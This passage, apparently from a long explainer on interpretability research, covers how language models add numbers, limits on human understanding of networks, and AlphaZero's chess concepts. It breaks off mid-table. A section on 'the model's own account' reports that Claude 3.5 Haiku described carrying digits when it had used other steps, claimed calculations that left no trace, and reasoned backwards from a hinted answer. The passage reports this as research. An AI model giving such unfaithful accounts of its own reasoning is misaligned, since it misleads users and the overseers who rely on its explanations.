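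Nanda and colleagues also wrote that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would require automated methods. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) tests one such method for finding features on a network that does modular addition, because researchers already know which features the method should find there.

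## How large language models add two numbers

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict all kinds of text. Three groups of researchers have nevertheless worked out a good deal about how such models add small numbers, although their accounts look quite different.

### From "36+59=" to a next token

A language model first splits its text into tokens, here "36", "+", "59" and "=". Many models use a single token for each whole number up to some limit, which is 361 in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 999 in Meta's Llama 3.1. As in the modular addition network, each of these tokens is only a label.

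The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. GPT-J uses lists of 4,096 numbers and has 28 layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Then 16,384 units calculate something from each list and add the result to it. After the last layer, the list at "=" determines a score for every token the model could write next. If "95" has the highest score, the model's most likely answer is 95. The model does all this in a single pass, so it can't write down a carried 1 along the way.

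### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that do arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, the larger with 70 billion weights. They used sums, differences, products and quotients that the models answered correctly, such as 226 − 68. To test whether a part of the model mattered, they ran the model on a second problem, such as 21 + 17, and copied the part's activation from that run into the first. If the answer moved from 158 towards 38, the part was important.

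Nikankin and colleagues report their most detailed results for the smaller Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the "=" position, where units in the later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with averages, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Within the circuit, about 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough, roughly 1.5 per cent of the units in those layers.

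Many of these units follow a simple rule. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single rule is enough to identify the answer, but several together can be. The table shows a made-up example for 36 + 59, in which each rule adds one point to the answers that fit it.

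| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 80 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum is between 90 and 109 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 3 | 2 | **4** | 2 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A program that compared each unit's activity with a list of possible rules found a match for 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. The researchers then switched off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off units from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more.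 In Pythia, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. On problems the model got wrong, the matching units raised the correct answer's score by less in total than on problems it got right, even though slightly more units matched.

In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. But the earliest version Nikankin and colleagues studied had already completed 23,000 of its 143,000 training steps and was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier change like the jump late in the modular addition network's training.

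### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models represent numbers. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

Researchers found that part of a model's representation of a number grows steadily with the number. Other parts trace circles as the number increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the steady growth and the circular motion form a helix, like the thread of a screw.

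A model that represents numbers this way could add them by adding angles, as the modular addition network does. The table shows how this works for 36 + 59.

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
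| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, 195, 295 and so on |

The line helps with the hundreds, since 95 and 195 are far apart on it.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59, and replaced its activations for 12 with those the helix formula gave for 36. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the correct answer (95 in this example) by an average of 7.21. Inserting the model's real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34. A summary of the same size that assumed no particular shape raised it by 6.13, and a set of ordinary powers (a, a², a³ and so on) by only 3.09. So the helix captures most of what the model uses to add.

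The helix did worse than the summary with no assumed shape when the model had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve x − a = 0. The representation of a number probably has some structure that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and units in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. With only 1 per cent of its units working normally and the rest held at their average activations, the model still answered 80 per cent of the sums correctly. When they replaced the inputs of those units with fitted waves and lines, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

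But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the units use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition network. They found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama 3.1, which has more complicated units. A model that reads each digit as a separate token would need a further procedure to combine the digits.

### A rough size and a last digit

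Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in the model often do several unrelated jobs, so they trained a second network to imitate Haiku's units using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given text, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows showing how much each one raises or lowers the others and the final answer.

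The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

Both paths then contribute to the answer. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate replaces the carried 1. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, but an estimate in the nineties already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The estimate doesn't have to be exact as long as its range contains only one number with the right last digit.

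In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the paths by reversing the activity of chosen features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the rough size. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the same logic predicted 92, but the model answered 91. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the rough-size path but not the last-digit path.

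The model needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9 because a single feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Suppose one is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions from 1, 4, 2 and 3 must then add up to more than twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of those sums must also activate the feature, although neither makes 5. Detecting a sum of 5 therefore requires earlier features that respond to particular combinations of numbers.

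These features act as a small look-up table, which recalls Gallistel and King's complaint about neural networks. But the table covers 100 pairs of last digits, not all 10,000 sums, and the model also uses it in text where no sum is written out. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

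### Do the accounts conflict?

Rules and waves can both describe the same unit. Suppose a unit's input follows the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10). The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and negative when it ends in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. The unit therefore follows a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, and it also follows a rule, because it responds to sums with a last digit near 5. Similarly, a wave that repeats every 100 numbers can act as a rule about rough size.

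Ameisen and colleagues found rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues, but connected in stages, so they call them a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag. They also regard their work as complementary to the helix account, since some of the features they found respond in patterns much like the waves in GPT-J. In Marr's terms, the helix describes the representation, and the rules describe what the model does with it.

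Some differences remain. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these features well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J multiplies waves in the step they couldn't isolate, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found stored pairs of digits in Haiku. The two models may add differently, or the stored pairs may be how units carry out a rotation. To find out, researchers would have to explain that step in a single model.

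Researchers also disagree about whether the models have an algorithm at all. Nikankin and colleagues say that they don't, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use the clock algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. It is partly about the word "algorithm", because a fixed set of rules that add points to answers is also an algorithm in Marr's sense. Nikankin and colleagues mean that the models lack a robust procedure like column addition, which gives the right answer for any numbers. They are right that GPT-J doesn't add reliably, since it gets about a fifth of sums below 100 wrong.

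### Carrying in longer sums

None of this explains how models add numbers too long for a single token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, whereas the schoolbook method starts from the right. It therefore has to account for carries from the columns to the right before writing their digits.

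In 147 + 256 + 396, the hundreds column adds up to 6, the tens to 18 and the units to 19. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential of the hundreds column as 18/10 + 19/100, or 1.99. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the first digit is 7 and the answer is 799. If the model estimated the potential slightly too high, at 2.01, it would carry 2 and write 8. With 346 in place of 396, the potential would be 1.49, and a small error wouldn't change the carry.

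The activations in the model's last layer are consistent with this account. Cases with the same column sum lie along a path in order of their carry potential, and wrong answers cluster in the gaps where the carry changes. If the model estimates the potential with some random noise, errors should be common when the true potential is near a whole number and rare elsewhere. Wen and colleagues found this pattern.

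The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, a probe could often still read the right one. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the researchers used these readings to detect and correct mistakes while the model was answering, and its accuracy improved.

A carry that depends on a continuous estimate is closer to the rough-size path in Haiku than to a cash register's carry, which is always a whole number. The two models read numbers differently, though. Qwen3-4B is smaller than GPT-J, so the result is weak evidence of how the largest current models add. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

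### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But the attribution graph for the sum it had just given showed the same features as before, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit.

The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Ameisen and colleagues got more informative evidence by reversing the features for 6 + 9. If the model added the columns separately, losing that result should make it uncertain about both the last digit and the carry, so any answer from 80 to 99 would be possible. The answers spread over a range of only about 5, which is consistent with the model still having a rough estimate of the sum.

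Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason why the model's explanation of addition differs from how it adds. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, who describe carrying. But it has to learn to add without any such guide, and nothing in its training forces the explanation and the method to agree.

The model's reply is a valid way to show that 36 + 59 is 95, and a pupil could learn from it, but it is not a faithful explanation because the model used different steps. Anyone who used it to predict what would happen when researchers interfered with the model would make mistakes. A model's account of its own method is therefore a hypothesis to test, just as a researcher's account would be.

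One reply about one sum can't show that such accounts are always wrong. The model also gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped to produce it. Anthropic looked at cases in which the model wrote out its working first. For the square root of 0.64, the features showed that the model went through the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that led to the suggested answer.

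### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, the version of Haiku in which 30 million features replace the original units. Ameisen and colleagues report that the features reproduce the units' output with an average error of 21.7 per cent. They built a similar replacement for a smaller research model with 18 layers. On a test that left out easy predictions, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original model only half the time.

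To study a particular text, the researchers add error terms to the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's. These terms appear in the graph as extra sources of influence, but nobody can say what they represent. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for harmful software. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

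The method also reuses the original model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens each attention head copies from, without explaining them. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed little beyond a feature that marked option B as correct and led Haiku to choose it. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the weaker ones and group similar features by hand. They therefore test their conclusions on the original model. The replacement model and the original respond similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grow in later layers.

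Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The examples they published come from those successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a text of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published two months later, announced tools that let other researchers make such graphs for popular models with published weights.

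Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues used these plots to correct many mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had mistaken the feature for the digits 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They expect their labels to be less accurate for tasks such as refusing a harmful request, where nobody can list every possible case.

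The concepts in these accounts, such as last digits, ranges and angles, are familiar, but researchers may be more likely to find concepts they already have. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their types of rule from patterns that people could recognise. The units that matched none of these rules had no clear pattern. They might follow a mixture of ordinary rules or a rule that nobody has thought of, and their failure to match doesn't show which.

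## Limits set by memory, compression and computing time

Some of the units that help a language model add follow no rule that researchers could recognise. They may follow no short rule, or their rule may involve more quantities than a person can think about at once. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind. Mathematicians have proved limits on how far anyone can shorten a description and, given one widely held assumption, on how fast anyone can solve certain problems. Unlike cognitive closure, these limits don't depend on guesses about which concepts a mind can form.

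### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds information while a person thinks about it. In 1956, George Miller suggested that people can remember about seven items at a time. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviewed a wide range of evidence and put the limit at three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but four chunks.

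The same article reports that people can recall around eight digits and nearly six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate about what the limit is and how to measure it. Learning can fit more into each chunk. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people who were stopped from silently repeating what they had heard recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. This helps to explain why a good description matters, since many people can remember that the modular addition network uses five frequencies but nobody can keep track of its 433 units.

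People also forget which items belong together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list, because they remembered the words but not where each one belonged. Someone tracing a circuit in their head would probably similarly struggle to remember which activation belonged to which unit.

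Relating several things at once is harder still. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Suppose watering a plant adds 6 centimetres of growth in the sun and 2 in the shade. This 4-centimetre difference in the benefit of water is a two-way interaction. If the sun raises the benefit by 4 centimetres in sandy soil but only 1 in clay, the difference of 3 is a three-way interaction. In a four-way interaction, that difference would depend on a fourth variable, such as the species of plant.

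People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way ones. Halford told UQ News (2005), his university's news service, that more complex interactions are logically possible but "not cognitively manageable".

The researchers chose this task because people have to consider all the variables together. But anyone with paper can break the calculation into steps. If each of five variables has two values, a person can calculate a five-way interaction from 32 averages with 31 subtractions. They may still be unable to picture the result, but they can use it to make predictions. The experiment therefore shows a limit on what people can understand without aids, which doesn't mean that anything beyond that limit is permanently unintelligible.

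### Predicting a model from its formula

Even a formula that fits on one line can be hard to use well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people could predict a simple model's outputs and catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Its shorter version was:

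price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group saw this formula, and another saw a longer one with six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Two more groups used the same models without seeing how they worked, and a fifth group had no model. For each of 12 flats, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

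People who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the long formula did worst, behind even the groups that saw no formula.

One of the flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 was for the two extra bathrooms. Most people would find that price absurd, but participants who had seen a formula corrected it less than those who hadn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

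Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning about the layout also largely removed the difference.

The participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 each, and anyone with a calculator could have predicted the model's prices exactly. Their errors show that people can have a correct explanation and still use it badly, but they don't show that people couldn't understand the model. The researchers had seen from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the flat it mispriced.

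### Most strings have no short description

People can get past the limits of working memory with paper, colleagues and enough time, if a network has an explanation they can take in piece by piece. A counting argument shows that most conceivable networks have no short explanation.

A computer stores a network's weights as a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A description that is more than k bits shorter than the string has at most n − k − 1 bits. Counting the empty description as one, the number of descriptions that short is

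1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string. So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, or fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ, have a description more than k bits shorter than themselves. For four-bit strings and k = 1, only 7 descriptions are short enough, and there are 16 strings. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

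The 227,000 weights of the modular addition network take up about 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. Fewer than 1 in 2⁷²⁰⁰⁰ of all possible settings of those weights can be described in even 1 per cent fewer bits. But different settings can give identical answers, for instance if two units swap places along with their connections, so counting networks' different input-output behaviours is fairer than counting their settings.

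The network answers 12,769 sums, and each answer can be any of 113 numbers. Writing out a table of answers takes 12,769 × log₂ 113, or about 87,000 bits. Nearly all possible tables have no description much shorter than that. If a network reproduced one of these tables, no compact rule would describe its answers, and the best explanation of them would be little better than a printed list.

A trained network that generalises is atypical, however. In a typical table, the answers to 30 per cent of the sums don't help predict the rest, so a network trained on them would get about 1 in 113 of the others right. Nanda and colleagues' network got nearly all of the others right, which it could do only because its table follows a pattern. That pattern, addition modulo 113, is also easy to state.

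A network that generalises has learned some pattern, but the pattern need not be short. A language model has to store capital cities, irregular verbs and many other facts that don't follow from one another. An accurate description of everything it has learned might fill a library. People could still understand each fact, just as they can understand each entry in an encyclopaedia that nobody could condense to a page.

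A short description may also explain very little. A short training program, with its data and random starting point, completely specifies a trained network but doesn't explain how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: how many things it mentions, how many bits it takes to write down, and how long the shortest program that produces it is. One explanation can be simpler than another by one of these measures and more complex by a different one.

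Lillicrap and Kording hoped for a proof that some networks have no compact description. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin makes that difficult. A program could search all possible proofs for one showing that a particular string has no description shorter than a billion bits, then print the first such string it found. The program itself would be much shorter than a billion bits, but it would describe the string, so the proof would be wrong. If our methods of proof never lead to false conclusions, no such proof exists. Counting shows that nearly all long strings are incompressible, but beyond a certain length nobody can prove that a particular string is. A proof about a particular network would have to use a narrower idea of description, such as a circuit with few units.

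### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running each step. He has suggested that learned systems may be like this, and that training may find a computation that happens to work but has no neat mechanism for researchers to discover.

Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one above. Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Starting from a single black cell, the black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so one can find the colour of any cell in the millionth row without drawing the rows in between. Under Rule 30, a cell is black if either the cell to its upper left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and to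 its upper right is, but not both. Parts of the resulting pattern look random, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

Nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible, meaning that no simpler account of its computation exists. The weights of a network trained to do modular addition looked meaningless until researchers found that the network used trigonometry to do the addition.

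Irreducibility is also different from unintelligibility. Rule 30 takes a sentence or two to explain, and anyone can check how changing one cell affects the next row, but people can't skip ahead to later rows. A language model produces each token in a fixed number of steps, which a computer runs in a moment, so the difficulty is finding out what the steps mean. A model that writes thousands of tokens and builds on its own output is a better candidate for irreducibility. Even then, a system that is irreducible in detail can be simple on a larger scale. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but a simple law relates its pressure and temperature, and Wolfram accepts that shortcuts exist for some parts of an irreducible system's behavior.

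### Finding a circuit can take too long

Even if a network contains a small circuit that people could understand, someone still has to find it. A network with only 50 units has 2⁵⁰ possible groups of units, about a thousand trillion. A computer that tested a million groups a second would take about 36 years to test them all, and every extra unit would double the time.

Some problems can be solved much faster than by trying every possible solution. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square. Other problems seem to lack such a method. A computer can quickly check whether a school timetable has any clashes, but nobody knows a method that can quickly find a clash-free timetable for every school. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence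 for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would provide a fast way of solving everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out the difficulty of many searches researchers would like to run on networks. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of units, but transformers also contain such layers. The table gives some of the results.

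| What researchers want to find | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer by itself | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A few units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few units that carry an answer over when their activations are copied into other runs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Units that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Tractable | Not known |
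| A working circuit of any size, with one unit known to be essential | Tractable | Not known |

Finding a small circuit that works is harder when it must work on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. A network with 100 on-off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, far too many to run. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on the tested examples can fail on others.

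Limiting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't generally make these problems tractable, and approximation doesn't either. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, including accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest and using a method that is right only with high probability. None works for the main hard searches, such as finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer by itself.

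The problem in the last row of the table is tractable because researchers can switch off units one after another, stopping when the next removal would change the answer. With 512 units, this takes at most 512 runs. The remaining circuit still gives the answer, but it may contain many units it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues note that a widely used automated method also removes one part at a time, which would explain why it often finds a useful circuit but not the smallest one.

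Questions about inputs can be just as hard. Lucie, the mortgage applicant, might ask for the fewest facts in her record that were enough to guarantee her rejection, whatever else it contained. If a single unit made the decision, the bank could answer by starting with the facts that counted most against her. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) showed that this kind of question is much harder for networks with several layers. Adolfi and colleagues later found that the question is NP-hard even with one layer of units between input and output.

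The problem also applies to brains. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that finding circuits, even approximately, would still be intractable if neuroscientists overcame their other obstacles.

These are worst-case results, so they rule out a method that is fast for every network but don't show how hard the search is for any particular one. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete searches into a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues work on finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

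The same limits apply to machines. If a computer would need longer than the age of the universe to find a circuit, a cleverer mind using the same search would face the same problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from a defect in human understanding. The circuit might be easy to follow once someone had found it, as a solved sudoku is easy to check. Because a network has a finite number of units, a search with unlimited time would always end. NP-hardness could keep a computation unexplained for as long as there are people, but it can't make the computation permanently unintelligible in the sense of having no explanation they could understand.

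### More than one explanation

A search can also turn up too many explanations. Researchers reported in 2025 that several incompatible explanations can fit the same small network.

Sometimes a network contains more than one mechanism for the same task. Suppose it has to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could test that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also test for A without B or B without A. A network with spare units might do both, and either circuit would give the right answers by itself. Someone who had found only one circuit would have a faithful explanation of it but an incomplete explanation of the network, and would be surprised when the network still worked with that circuit removed.

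In other cases the explanations describe the same parts in different terms. For example, a unit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true. If 0 means true, the same unit computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. The two descriptions agree about every activation and every possible intervention, so no experiment on that unit could show that only one is right, and there is no hidden fact to discover. In the crab's stomach, by contrast, the physical circuits themselves differ from animal to animal.

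There can also be rival explanations because nobody has run the test that would distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of two conflicting accounts of shuffling networks, which Wu and colleagues later compared.

When several explanations fit equally well, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring those that are simple, predict new observations and are hard to vary. They score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. Suppose a researcher adds an exception that takes 20 bits to write and makes the observed data 1,000 times more probable. The better fit adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the score, but the added complexity subtracts 20, so the score falls by about 10 bits and the exception isn't worth adding.

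Having several explanations therefore limits knowledge only where they predict different results and nobody can run the experiment that would separate them. Researchers can usually intervene on any unit in an artificial network, although they may not know which intervention to try. In a living brain, the necessary experiment may not be feasible, so researchers could be unable to rule out either of two incompatible explanations, even though they fully understand both.

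## Teaching a chess program's concepts to grandmasters

People may also fail to understand an explanation because it depends on a concept they don't have. Programs that play board games are a good place to look for such concepts, because they beat the best human players and anyone can check whether their moves work. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators, and it went on to win. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), people have yet to understand the general concept behind that move.

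### Concepts that only the machine has

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts with two sets. C_M contains the concepts a machine can understand, and C_H contains those a person can understand immediately. Some concepts may be in C_M but not in C_H, and people might learn some of these through effort, a good explanation or a translation into familiar terms. Alien concepts are the ones people could not understand by any of these means.

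Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle of explanatory optimism says that people could understand everything important in an intelligent machine's behaviour, provided the machine's knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". Their weak principle says that people can understand most of it. They compare the idea to Deutsch's argument from universal computers, but they leave the class for others to define, so nobody can yet test either principle exactly.

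Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for this precondition of mechanistic interpretability. One important alien concept would refute the strong principle, though researchers could still explain the rest of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the weak principle were false, researchers should consider working on something else. A field's need for an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true, so it helps to look at a case where researchers tried to teach people a machine's concepts.

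### Finding a direction in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still decode many human chess concepts from the network's activations.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the other. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts that matter in these positions late in its training.

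They treated a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, given by a list v with one number for each unit. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied each activation in the list z by the matching number in v and added up the products, which gives v · z.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest v for which

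v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of an inferior line. The simplest v is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of them zero.

Suppose a layer has three units. Their activations are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1) in the inferior line. The direction (1, 0, 0) works because it gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the inferior line. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails at the second step, where it gives 1 for the preferred line and 2 for the inferior one. The real layers had 16,384 units. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

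The researchers searched two layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games did not. In one of them, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The positions themselves varied in about the same number of directions, 728 and 730, so more varied positions don't explain the difference. But the absence of a plan from grandmasters' games doesn't show that they couldn't understand it, because it may never have occurred to them.

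### Choosing what to teach

The researchers first kept only concepts they could teach to another network. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained the pupil to imitate the finished program on some of those positions and tested it on others. Pupils learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

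They then tested whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a set of directions found in human games, and then from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a closer match at every set size they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

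The experiment was a poor search for alien concepts, because nobody tried to teach people the concepts that the first filter removed. The 97.6 per cent is not a count of alien concepts, since the candidates included familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. A concept that passed the filter might still be impossible for people to learn, because the pupil shared its teacher's design and people don't.

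### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had won world championship titles. Each was assigned three or four concepts, different for each player and 13 in all. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

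| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
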